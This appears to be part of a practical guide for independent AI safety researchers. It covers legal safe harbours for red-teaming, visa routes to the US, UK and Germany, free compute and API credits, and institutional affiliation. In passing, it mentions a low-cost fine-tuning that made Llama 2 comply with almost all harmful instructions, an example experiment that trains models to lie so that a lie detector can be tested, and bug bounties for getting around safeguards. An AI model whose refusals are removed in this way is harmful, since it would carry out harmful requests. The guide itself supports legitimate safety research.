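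### Have developers promised not to punish outside testers?

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers' terms and enforcement made some researchers afraid to test models or publish the results. It proposed two voluntary commitments from developers. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

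More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven companies in the 2024 paper offered comprehensive protection, even though many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

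HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour covers tests of how a model behaves and whether its safeguards hold. HackerOne's older safe harbour covers conventional security flaws, and a company may adopt either one alone.

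Independent researchers appear to qualify for protection under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which defines good faith by how and why someone does the research and does not require an employer or university. Under the guidance, a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. But the guidance describes protection from legal action, not from account bans, and each company can still decide which of its systems researchers may test.

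Companies also have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on the older one by default. Neither HackerOne's guidance nor CyberScoop's report names a leading AI developer that has adopted the AI version. The engineer can check a company's HackerOne page for a badge before she begins.

Some developers have narrower rules of their own. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, covers testing whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability. Researchers must do only what is needed to prove that the flaw exists, and may not disclose it to anyone else without notice from the company. OpenAI's bug bounty programme rewards outsiders for useful reports of security flaws. Independent researchers can use schemes like these to report a data leak, but the schemes may not cover a study of a model's honesty.

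Since the summer of 2026, developers have made more commitments to selected evaluators than to outside researchers in general. The White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for external assessments of their safety practices, but none of the four commitments in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* protects uninvited testers. OpenAI later gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An independent researcher could benefit by working with one of these organisations, if its agreement with OpenAI allowed it.

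Otherwise, the engineer's best protection is written permission from the developer. It should state which models she may test, whether the developer will leave her account open and when she may publish. If she has a Model A sponsor, the permission should cover both her and the sponsor.

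## How can an independent researcher get a visa?

An independent alignment researcher from Canada wanted to settle in the United States or Britain for several years. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The researcher asked on two online forums whether any organisation sponsored visas for independents. Canadians can get some visas that most foreigners can't, but these generally require a job. The researcher could live in London for two years without one, but had no guarantee of being able to stay longer. The only suggestion was to ask a university, and the researcher wasn't sure a university would support someone who brought their own funding.

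It was good advice, at least for the United States, where a university can host a foreign researcher without paying them. Most other work visas are harder to get with only a grant. A grant shows that researchers can support themselves, but most immigration systems also require an employer, host or agent to take responsibility for them. The features that can make a grant look like a fellowship for tax purposes, such as the lack of a supervisor or any duty to provide services, also make it look less like a job.

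### J-1: a host and outside money

The J-1 is a US exchange visa, and its research scholar category allows stays of up to five years. *J-1 Research Scholar Visa Status* (2025), a guide from the US think tank IFP, explains that the research site, the programme sponsor and the funder can all be separate.

The programme sponsor is an organisation that the State Department has authorised to bring in exchange visitors. It issues the certificate the researcher needs and monitors their stay. Major research universities can be sponsors, and so can a few "umbrella" nonprofits that sponsor people at other organisations. IFP names the American Immigration Council, Cultural Vistas and Cenet among these nonprofits. A small AI safety nonprofit can therefore host a J-1 researcher without its own State Department authorisation if an umbrella organisation agrees to sponsor the researcher.

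The programme sponsor must confirm that the researcher has qualifying health insurance and enough money to live on. The money can come from a grant awarded to the researcher personally, and in some cases from savings. A grant agreement is therefore useful evidence here, although it helps little with most work visas.

A fiscal sponsor could be the host, the source of the money or both, but it could issue the certificate only if it had State Department authorisation. It would also need somewhere for the researcher to work in person, which may be a problem if all its staff work from home. A desk in a university laboratory or a shared research office would be easier to justify than a room at home.

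The main government charges in 2025 were a $220 registration fee and $185 for the visa itself, which Canadians don't need. Umbrella organisations set their own charges, so a researcher should get a quote.

Once a research scholar's J-1 programme ends, they normally have to wait 24 months before starting another in the same category, even if a one-year grant meant they used only one of the five years allowed. Someone who expects a second grant should ask the programme sponsor about an extension well before the end date. Some J-1 visitors must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, depending on who funded them and whether their government has told the US it needs their skills.

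In July 2026 the government published a rule that would have required exchange visitors to apply for an extension after at most four years. A federal court struck it down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026), so J-1 researchers can still generally stay for as long as their programme lasts and they follow its terms. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reported in November that federal agencies were investigating alleged misuse of exchange programmes at elite research institutions, so universities may be more careful about whom they host.

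### H-1B: a job at a research nonprofit

The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled employees. It lasts three years, with a possible three-year extension, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). The employer petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) and must show that the job needs a degree in a relevant field and promise to pay at least the local going rate for the occupation. In the San Francisco Bay Area, that rate could be more than a typical research grant can cover.

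The Department of Homeland Security, USCIS's parent department, rewrote many of the H-1B rules in December 2024. Under DHS (2024), the employer needs a legal presence in the United States and a genuine job offer for the requested start date, but it doesn't have to list the worker's daily tasks for the whole period. A Model A sponsor with a signed grant agreement might meet these conditions, since it would employ the researcher, but a Model C sponsor that only made a grant would not. A sponsor has little to show USCIS while the researcher is waiting for a funder's decision.

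Most employers compete for 65,000 H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. The selection now favours better-paid jobs, and successful applicants normally start in October. Few one-year grants fit that timetable. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit and can petition at any time.

Before the 2024 rule, a nonprofit qualified for this exemption only if it was "primarily engaged" in research. Now research need only be a "fundamental activity". This could help AI safety sponsors, because under Model A the research legally belongs to the sponsor. A sponsor that hosts mainly research projects could argue that research is one of its fundamental activities, which would be harder for a general sponsor with hundreds of unrelated projects. USCIS decides on the evidence in each petition, so a sponsor that has already won the exemption is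 a much safer choice than one with only a plausible argument.

A worker can also be exempt even if the employer isn't, provided they spend at least half their time on essential work that advances a fundamental purpose of a qualifying organisation, such as a university. BERI, which hires people on behalf of university groups, seems well placed to use this rule. An independent researcher who works closely with a professor could ask whether the collaboration would count.

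A researcher could instead set up a US company and have it petition for her visa. If she owns more than half of the company or holds most of the votes, USCIS limits the first approval and the first extension to 18 months each. That would cover a one-year grant, but the company would still need a real job to offer and would probably have to compete for one of the limited visas.

### Where the $100,000 payment stands

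President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions in September 2025. Before then, employers paid filing fees of $2,000 to $5,000, depending on their size. *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026) reported that the courts were still blocking the payment as of 30 November 2026.

The courts have disagreed about whether the payment is legal. A judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025. A Massachusetts court struck it down on 8 June 2026, finding that it was a tax, which the president had no authority to impose. On 24 July an appeals court refused to pause that ruling, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

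On 18 September, Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B payment until 21 September 2027. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026), an alert for employers, said USCIS might start collecting it again immediately. But a California judge blocked the payment, including its extension, on 30 September. The government appealed on 9 October and has said the dispute could reach the Supreme Court, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026).

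*US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites a law firm as saying that USCIS has begun to approve some petitions without the payment. Other petitions had stalled past the agency's 15-business-day limit for employers who pay for faster service. An employer that files now risks a delay, and should ask a lawyer what would happen if the government won its appeals.

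The payment would matter most to people outside the United States. It covers new petitions for workers who are abroad without a valid H-1B visa, and petitions that require the worker to enter through a border post. It would therefore apply to Canadians, even though they don't need a visa stamp. The exemptions Mondaq lists depend on the worker's location and existing status, and none is for research nonprofits. An employer can ask USCIS to find that the work is in the national interest, but a small charity shouldn't rely on that.

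A separate proposal would add a fee of $103,265 to every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The fee would apply to almost anyone getting a new visa, including people already in the country (Caldwell, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*). It was still a proposal in October. Research nonprofits exempt from the limit would not have to pay it.

Foreign students who finish a degree in the United States are in a better position. They can usually switch to an H-1B from inside the country without the $100,000 payment, though Mondaq's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) warns that the payment may still apply if USCIS decides they must collect the visa abroad. Many can also work for a year after graduation on their student status. They can be self-employed in their field during that year, so it may be the simplest way to spend a first research grant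 in the United States. A two-year extension for science graduates requires an employer.

### O-1A: strong evidence and a petitioner

The O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual limit and doesn't require a minimum wage for the occupation. The first approval can last up to three years, and each extension is usually for one year.

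An applicant without a major international prize must satisfy at least three of eight criteria. For an AI safety researcher, the most realistic are usually publishing papers, reviewing other people's papers and making original contributions of major significance. A high salary counts too, but grants are seldom large enough. USCIS then considers whether the whole record puts the applicant among the small percentage at the top of the field. Three papers and some peer review won't be enough if few people have used the work. Letters from researchers who have built on it would help. A grant is weaker evidence than a prize, because it mostly pays for future work.

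Researchers can't petition for an O-1A in their own name, but a US employer or agent can petition for them, and guidance that USCIS issued in January 2025 also allows a company they own to do so. This makes the O-1A the most flexible US work visa for established independent researchers. A Model A sponsor could petition as the employer. If the researcher preferred a direct grant, an agent or the researcher's own company could petition, but would need to provide contracts and a description of the planned work, so a one-year grant may lead to a one-year approval.

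Under the fee schedule that took effect in 2024, a nonprofit or small employer pays $530 for the petition. Faster processing costs around $3,000 more. The lawyer's bill is usually the largest cost, because it covers assembling the evidence, including a written opinion from a peer group or expert.

### TN: quick, if the job is on the list

TN status comes from the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. A Canadian can apply at the border with a letter from a US employer and proof of citizenship and qualifications. Approval can come the same day and last up to three years. The fee has long been about $50, and there is no annual limit on the number of people approved.

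The job must be on the agreement's list of professions, which includes engineers, mathematicians and computer systems analysts but not AI safety researchers. The employer would therefore have to show that the research falls under one of the listed professions and that the applicant has the right qualification for it. If someone with a philosophy degree who studies language models applies as an engineer, a border officer may refuse them.

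A TN holder can't be self-employed in the United States, even through a company she controls, so a direct or Model C grant doesn't work. A Model A sponsor could write the letter. This is probably the smallest request a Canadian can make of a sponsor, because it costs little and involves no lottery.

### Green cards without an employer

Two US routes let researchers apply for themselves, and both lead to permanent residence. The EB-1A is for people of extraordinary ability. Its standard is similar to the O-1A's but generally harder to meet in practice, and applicants need at least three of ten types of evidence. The national interest waiver is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability, and it removes the usual requirement of a job offer. Applicants have to show that their work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the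 country would benefit from waiving that requirement.

AI safety researchers can make a reasonable case for national importance, especially if government bodies use or cite their work. With only a year of funding, it is harder for a researcher to show that they are well placed to advance the field. A series of grants or a letter from a future funder would help. A fiscal sponsor isn't necessary for either route, though one could confirm the researcher's funding.

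Under the 2024 fee schedule, an individual pays $1,015 to petition and, if already in the United States, $1,440 to apply for the green card. The petition alone doesn't authorize work. An applicant may wait months for a decision and then longer for a green card to become available. People born in India or China can wait many years. Few people could use these routes to start a one-year grant on time. A pending petition can also complicate a TN or J-1 application, because both require the applicant to intend to leave the country.

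### The United Kingdom

Britain has several visas that don't require an employer. All of them allow self-employment, so a researcher can use them with a direct grant. A fiscal sponsor has no formal role in any of them.

The Global Talent visa is the best for a long stay because it lasts up to five years at a time and can lead to permanent residence. Applicants need an endorsement unless they have won one of certain prizes. The national academies and UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, assess researchers. A separate process covers digital technology, including people early in their careers who show "exceptional promise". The quicker research routes require a senior post, a recognised fellowship or a grant from an approved funder with an approved host. A grant from an AI safety fund is unlikely to qualify, so most independent researchers would need a full review of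 their publications and references.

Britain's High Potential Individual visa is for people who earned a degree in the past five years from a leading overseas university on the Home Office's list. The visa lasts two years, or three for someone with a doctorate, and can't be extended. The government doubled the number of eligible universities in November 2025 and limited applications to 8,000 a year.

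The Youth Mobility Scheme is for young people from certain countries. Canadians aged 18 to 35 can stay for two years and extend for a third. This is probably the London visa the researcher on the forums meant. Self-employed people on the scheme can't have employees or own more than £5,000 of business equipment. Renting chips from a cloud company shouldn't break that limit, but buying a powerful workstation might.

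| UK visa | Application fee, 2025 | Health surcharge per year | Total for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Talent, with endorsement | £766 | £1,035 | £2,836 |
| High Potential Individual | £880 | £1,035 | £2,950 |
| Youth Mobility | £319 | £776 | £1,871 |

The Home Office often raises fees in April, so applicants should check the current amounts. The surcharge gives them access to the National Health Service.

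In Britain, too, a university can sponsor a visiting researcher for up to two years through the Government Authorised Exchange visa, even if the money comes from elsewhere. A direct grant doesn't qualify a researcher for an ordinary Skilled Worker visa, which requires an employer with a Home Office licence and a job that pays enough.

### Germany and the rest of the European Union

Germany gives residence permits to freelancers in the liberal professions, which include scientific work. A first permit can last up to three years. Applicants must show how they will support themselves and prove that they have adequate health insurance, and those over 45 must also show that they have provided for retirement. Local offices often want letters from prospective clients. A researcher with one American funder and no clients should explain in writing how the grant works and, ideally, add letters from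 German collaborators. Canadians and Americans can enter without a visa and apply after they arrive, but should not start work until they have permission.

EU countries other than Denmark and Ireland also have a permit for researchers, based on a shared EU directive. It requires a hosting agreement with a research organisation, which in many countries needs government approval. The researcher's own grant can often cover the living costs. Like the J-1, this permit suits someone with a university laboratory willing to host them more than someone with only a fiscal sponsor.

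### Will a fiscal sponsor petition?

General descriptions of Model A sponsorship often list work visas among the sponsor's services. Legally, a sponsor that employs people can petition on their behalf, but it doesn't have to.

The services that AI safety sponsors advertise mostly help people who can already work where they live. Rethink Priorities, Ashgro and Convergence Analysis all hire people for their projects, but this doesn't commit them to petition for a foreign researcher's visa, so applicants need to know whether they will before signing.

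A sponsor has good reason to hesitate, because an H-1B petition adds government forms, a wage commitment and possible site visits, and the employer normally has to pay for the worker's journey home if it dismisses them early. Even if the project pays the lawyer, the petition could take much of the staff time that the fee covers. Larger employers are cautious too. Davies and Mochernak found California schools reluctant to hire abroad while the $100,000 payment was in doubt, even though they were short of teachers.

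A researcher should ask a sponsor which visas it has obtained in the past two years, who pays the lawyer and what would happen if the grant ended early. She can check some of the answers, because USCIS publishes data on each employer's H-1B petitions and the UK Home Office publishes a register of licensed sponsors. An organization that has never filed a petition may still agree to sponsor her, but she should allow several more months.

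### A Canadian with a one-year grant

Suppose a 29-year-old in Toronto has a one-year grant of $100,000. She finished a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto two years ago and has published three papers, which other researchers have cited a few dozen times. She would like to work in Berkeley but would accept London. The last column of the table is a judgement about her chances.

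| Route | Who applies or petitions? | Can a Model A sponsor help? | Her prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-1 research scholar | She applies with a certificate from a university or umbrella organisation | As host or source of funds | Good, if she finds a host |
| TN | She applies with a US employer's letter | Yes, as employer | Good, if the job fits a listed profession |
| H-1B | US employer | Yes, ideally one exempt from the limit | Poor for one year |
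| O-1A | US employer, agent or her own company | Yes, as employer | Weak until her work is better known |
| EB-1A or national interest waiver | She does | Only with evidence | Too slow |
| UK Global Talent | She does, with an endorsement | No need | Uncertain |
| UK High Potential Individual | She does | No need | Good |
| UK Youth Mobility | She does | No need | Very good |
| German freelance permit | She does | Only with evidence | Possible |

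To get to Berkeley, she should first write to researchers there whose work is close to hers and ask whether one would host her as a visiting scholar. She should attach the grant agreement to show that the university won't have to pay her a salary. At the same time, she can ask Model A sponsors about a TN letter. She will need a sponsor anyway if her funder can pay only charities.

An H-1B would be a poor use of her grant. After an 8% sponsor fee, a $7,200 health plan and $5,000 in filing fees, the sponsor could pay her at most about $74,100, less any lawyer's bill. That may be below the minimum salary for the job in Berkeley. If the courts restored the $100,000 payment, that alone would exceed the $92,000 left after the sponsor's fee.

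London is easier. She could arrive on the Youth Mobility Scheme with her direct grant and work there for two years. Under the rules as they stood in 2025, she could then switch to the High Potential Individual visa from inside Britain, because her degree would still be less than five years old. That would give her about four years in which she wouldn't need an employer and could build a record for the Global Talent visa. If she took the High Potential Individual visa first, she would have to leave Britain to apply for Youth Mobility. Time on either visa generally doesn't count towards permanent residence.

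A researcher from India with the same degree and papers would have fewer choices. Indians can't get TN status, and the British scheme for young Indian professionals chooses applicants by ballot. The best route to the United States would probably be a J-1 with a university host. For Britain, it would probably be the High Potential Individual visa, because eligibility depends on where someone studied, not on their nationality. Travel restrictions can also close US routes entirely to people from some countries.

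The researcher on the forums was also happy to stay in Canada and work remotely with collaborators, which needs no visa. Researchers can also make short trips to the United States as business visitors. They can attend conferences, consult colleagues, and sometimes do independent research, but they may not take pay from a US source for work they do there. Someone on an American grant should get legal advice before spending a summer in a Berkeley office as a visitor.

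## How do independents get computing power and access to models?

An independent researcher with a grant can usually rent enough computing power for a modest experiment within a day, using a credit card. Getting it free is much harder, because most of the best-known schemes require an institutional affiliation, offer only about $1,000 or have closed. The exception is the Foresight Institute, which took applications from individuals until 31 October 2026.

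A researcher's needs depend on the model. The software engineer with the $100,000 grant studies how language models work inside, so she needs open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download such a model, run it, alter it and record what happens inside it. But a model with 32 billion of these numbers takes up about 64 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have, so she rents specialised chips by the hour.

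Closed models run only on the developer's computers. Researchers send them text through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and get answers back. They pay for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average English word. They can't see the model's internal workings.

Some research also needs permissions that ordinary customers don't have, such as an exemption from the usage rules or access to a model before its release, and money alone rarely buys these. Retired models are easier to get. A researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment can ask for certain retired Claude models and pay the standard price, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

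### Who holds the account?

Under a direct grant or a Model C grant, the engineer opens the accounts in her own name. The cloud company charges her card, and the AI developer holds her responsible if she breaks its rules. Under Model A, the accounts belong to the sponsor, which is responsible to the developer for what she does. The sponsor can still discipline her under its own policies.

Fellowship programmes often give their researchers access to models through a shared account. Anthropic recommends this to programmes that apply for its free credits, because the organisers can add or remove people and monitor everyone's usage. But Anthropic measures rule-breaking across the organisation's whole account. If one fellow spent a week trying to get Claude to produce forbidden output, the others could lose access too.

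| | Direct or Model C grant | Model A sponsor | Fellowship programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account? | The researcher | The sponsor | Usually the programme |
| Who pays the bill? | The researcher, from her grant | The sponsor, from her project's fund | The programme, often up to a set budget |
| Who answers to the provider for misuse? | The researcher | The sponsor | The programme |
| What happens when she leaves? | She keeps the account | She may lose it | She normally loses access |

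A researcher who changes sponsors can also lose free credits. OpenAI issues research credits to the account and institution in the application and won't transfer them to new ones, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. If the engineer won credits through one sponsor and then moved to another, she would have to apply again. She should use the credits and copy her data before she leaves.

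A sponsor with several projects should ideally give each its own account, or at least its own spending limit. This also protects against the common accident of publishing code along with the secret key it uses to identify itself to an API. A stranger who finds the key can run up a bill overnight. On a direct grant, the engineer would have to pay the bill or persuade the provider to cancel it. Under Model A, the sponsor would probably take the money from her fund.

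### What would one experiment cost?

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a simple detector can identify lies from a model's internal activity. She takes an open-weight model, whose 32 billion parameters are published, and trains 20 versions of it to lie about different subjects. She then asks the original and each version 50,000 questions and records their internal activity. She also pays to have a closed model check a sample of 5,000 answers from each version to identify the lies.

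Training each version takes four chips for six hours, or 24 chip-hours. Recording takes two chips for five hours per version. She adds 50% more time for runs that fail or need repeating. The example uses a price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. For the closed model, it uses $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. These prices are illustrative, and she should replace them with current quotes before she applies for a grant.

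| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the code | 100 | $300 |
| Training 20 versions | 480 | $1,440 |
| Recording the activity of 21 versions | 210 | $630 |
| Failed and repeated runs | 345 | $1,035 |
| Storing one terabyte for three months | | $300 |
| Checking 105,000 answers with a closed model | | $284 |
| **Total** | **1,135** | **$3,989** |

At $2 an hour per chip, the total would be about $2,850, and at $5 it would be about $6,260. Carelessness can matter as much as the hourly rate. At $3 an hour per chip, accidentally leaving a four-chip machine on from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would waste $756.

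The experiment would use about 4% of her $100,000, or nearly a tenth of the average LTFF grant. It would cost more than BlueDot's average rapid grant of roughly $3,200, but much less than the $20,000 maximum. Some influential experiments cost even less. Researchers supported by the Center for AI Safety needed only a few hundred dollars to make Meta's Llama 2 model comply with almost all harmful instructions.

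Free API credits could pay for the $284 of checking in this budget, but not for the chips, which account for 85% of the cost. A $1,000 credit is worth more to someone who studies closed models. At the same prices, it would pay for about 370,000 of the engineer's short checks, or about 150 tests of how a model behaves on long tasks, if the model read two million tokens and wrote 50,000 in each test.

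Costs rise quickly with model size. The same experiment on a model ten times as large would need roughly $34,000 of chip time if the model used all its parameters for every token. That is a third of the engineer's grant, so free chip time would help substantially with work on this scale.

### Free credits from the developers

Anthropic's programme is the easiest for an independent to try. It gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits, occasionally more, for research on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers a priority. Anthropic doesn't list an affiliation as a requirement, and it reviews applications on the first Monday of each month.

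The odds are hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't publish how many applications succeed, and it sometimes receives thousands in a week. It replies only to successful applicants, so the engineer should budget as if she will get nothing. She can buy credits and start work in the meantime.

OpenAI also offers up to $1,000, but its FAQ limits the programme to people with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that do research. An unaffiliated researcher on a direct grant doesn't qualify, even though OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with limited institutional resources. A Model A sponsor might count as a research nonprofit, but one that only administers grants might not, because OpenAI excludes operational support.

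The company reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants then wait four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months for credits. The credits expire after a year. New accounts may also need a payment card before they can send requests at a higher rate, even if the credits cover all their use.

The programme may no longer be open. OpenAI was inviting applications in August 2026, but in September *OpenAI for Startups* (2026), an entry in an outside directory of startup offers, described the research route as discontinued. OpenAI's invitation is older but is the better evidence. Applicants should check that the form still works before asking a sponsor for paperwork.

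OpenAI's larger offer doesn't help independents. In July 2026 it promised free access to its models to 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026).

### Free chips and grants with computing

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on government-funded supercomputers and credits from private companies. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026 NSF, the US science funding agency that coordinates it, announced a permanent operations centre. NAIRR's stated interests include AI safety and research that makes AI easier to interpret.

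*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that applicants must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Only a few of the machines require US citizenship. Nonprofits of any size can qualify, so a Model A sponsor could probably make the engineer eligible. According to *NAIRR Program*, a guide from the participating supercomputing centre ALCF, reviewers won't consider requests from personal email addresses, so she would also need an address at the sponsor. Setting up her own company would be a weaker choice, because ALCF accepts small businesses only if they have federal grants.

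She could start with a small allocation on one machine for up to three months, which would let her test her code and measure how long each run takes. The application is an online form with an optional one-page document, and reviewers answer within two weeks. A full request is under three pages, and can take three months to approve and another one to three weeks to set up. Dahan and colleagues warn that applicants often fail to show how they calculated the hours they want. The engineer's budget table would be a good start, especially if she replaced her guesses with measured times.

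NAIRR users must make their results openly available and finish using the resources within 12 months. Some of the private offers are not always available. In January 2026, the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud services were paused, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still listed as partners.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lets researchers use its cluster of 256 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, for free. But by September 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Places were primarily for professors, according to an application form from earlier that year, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, which was closed to everyone. Schmidt Sciences had two AI safety calls in 2026, one offering $300,000 to $1 million and the other up to $5 million, according to *Funding*. Both closed in May. Almost no one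 on a small personal grant can therefore get access to the cluster.

Independents used to have a better option in the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 the project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and could add cloud computing and API credits. Independent teams anywhere in the world were eligible, according to the institute's *How to apply*. But the project normally paid monthly in arrears, so a researcher without savings might have struggled to cover the first month's rent and computing bills.

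The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is now closed. In March 2026 the institute expected to reopen it that summer (*Our priority research areas*), but by August it considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*). It expects to run more academic grant programmes, but these may be less open to independents. In 2025, for example, its smaller Challenge Fund required an affiliation with an academic institution, research body or nonprofit (*AISI Challenge Fund*).

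The Foresight Institute accepts individuals at its "nodes" in San Francisco and Berlin, which combine office space with access to private computing clusters. Applicants can ask for computing power, an office, a grant or any combination. The last deadline was 31 October 2026, and the review takes about three months, according to the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Grants in that round typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. The institute set quarterly deadlines earlier in the year, so another round may well follow.

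If it does, the engineer's location would help, because Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a node in person and San Francisco is a short train ride from Oakland. Her topic might not help, because the October round covered locally owned computing, coordination between people and AI systems, and AI for science, and she would have to explain how a lie detector for language models fits. Foresight also required grantees to publish their code, data and results openly. It doesn't say how much computing each project gets, so she should ask for a specific number of chip-hours.

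The table compares the schemes for someone who applies alone. The wait runs from the application, or from the deadline if there is one.

| Scheme | What it offers | Institution required? | Wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher access | $1,000 in credits | None stated | Up to about a month | Open in March 2026 |
| OpenAI researcher access | Up to $1,000 in credits | Yes | Up to about four and a half months | Open in August 2026, but see above |
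| NAIRR, start-up | One resource for up to three months | Yes, in the US | Two weeks | Open in 2026 |
| NAIRR, full request | Chips or credits for up to a year | Yes, in the US | Up to about four months | Open in 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Time on A100 chips | A Schmidt Sciences grant | Not stated | Closed to others in September 2025 |
| UK Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million, with computing | No | Eight to ten weeks in 2025 | Closed |
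| Foresight nodes | Computing, office space and grants | No | About three months | Deadline passed on 31 October 2026 |

A fellowship can provide far more computing than any of the credit schemes. Anthropic's four-month fellowship in 2026 came with about $15,000 a month for computing, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's description. That adds up to about $60,000, enough for 15 of the engineer's experiments. But she would have to win a place, and would probably have less freedom to choose her topic.

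### Identity checks and restricted models

Anyone in a supported country can use most commercial models without an institution, though the developer may ask them to verify their identity. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require "organisation verification" for some of its advanced models and features. An individual could pass it with a government identity document. Under Model A, the engineer may not be authorised to verify the account, so she should find out who at the sponsor can.

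Neither company's research programme helps people in countries where its API isn't available. A US sponsor is unlikely to solve this, since the company can restrict access based on the user's location.

A developer may want much more than an identity check before it grants special access. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. Researchers who receive its research credits must still follow its usage rules, even for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

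These limits don't affect the engineer, who works on open-weight models, and they have little effect on someone who studies whether chatbots flatter their users. They matter a great deal to an independent who wants to measure how well a closed model can break into a computer network. With ordinary access, she can test whether the model's safeguards hold, but if it refuses, she learns little about what it could do without them.

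Independents are probably at a disadvantage when developers choose testing partners. An organisation can offer secure computers, vetted staff and a contract that the developer can enforce. A researcher who works from her flat may be just as skilled but can't easily offer these. A Model A sponsor could sign the contract for her, but most sponsors are set up to run payroll and couldn't provide a secure laboratory.

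For red-teaming, Anthropic offers two alternatives to its research credits. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. People who look for ways around the safeguards can apply to its bug bounty programme.

Getting the exemption depends on knowing someone at the company, which is easier for people who work near its offices or have been through a fellowship. An independent without such contacts could propose a joint project to an evaluation organisation that already has access. She could also run the study on an open-weight model, which she can test without a developer's approval, though the results might not hold for the strongest closed models.

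## What does an institutional affiliation change?

An affiliation is most useful where it is required, as it is for many government grants and some free computing schemes. It is less clear that an affiliation makes research more credible. Experiments show that reviewers favour authors from famous universities and companies, but independent researchers can rarely get an affiliation with an institution that famous.

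### Four ways to get one

The software engineer with the $100,000 grant could print "Independent researcher" under her name, as many authors do. She could also work for a Model A sponsor, become an unpaid visitor at a university, or join a fellowship programme or virtual research institute. The table shows what each option usually provides. The last column describes RIIS 2.0, a virtual institute with unusually clear published terms.

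| | Sponsor's employee | University visitor | Fellowship programme | RIIS 2.0 member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name on papers | Usually, but ask | Yes | Usually, for work done there | Yes |
| Email address | Often | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |
| Library access | Rarely | Often | Only through a university | No |
| Ethics review | Rarely | Sometimes, with a staff member in charge | Depends on the host | No |
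| Government grants | If the sponsor will apply | Usually through a staff member | Rarely | Not at present |

A Model A sponsor employs the researcher, so she can truthfully list it as her affiliation on a paper. Some sponsored projects publish under their own names instead, so she should ask which the sponsor prefers. Under Model C, she only has a grant from the sponsor, so she should thank it in the acknowledgements rather than list it as her affiliation.

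A university visitor gets the most from an affiliation. Typically a professor invites her, the department approves, and she receives a title such as "visiting scholar", an email address and a library card. But her place depends heavily on that professor. Some universities charge visitors a fee or claim rights in inventions made with their equipment, so she should read the visitor agreement as carefully as she would a sponsor's.

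A fellowship programme gives researchers an affiliation for a few months. Researchers at MATS, for example, often list the programme on papers they wrote there. An affiliation on a paper normally shows where the author did the work, so a fellow can still list the programme if the paper comes out after it ends.

### What virtual research institutes provide

Virtual research institutes are cheap to join, but they provide much less than a university. The original Ronin Institute closed in 2024. Some of its former members helped create RIIS 2.0, a separate California charity that was incorporated in April 2025 and accepts scholars in every field.

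Applicants need academic achievement equivalent to at least a year of university study and must be actively pursuing scholarship. They must first attend an event, such as online office hours. At least two members review each application. A decision takes about 60 days, which is probably too long for someone with a deadline next month. Membership costs $100 a year, and people from low- and middle-income countries may get a discount.

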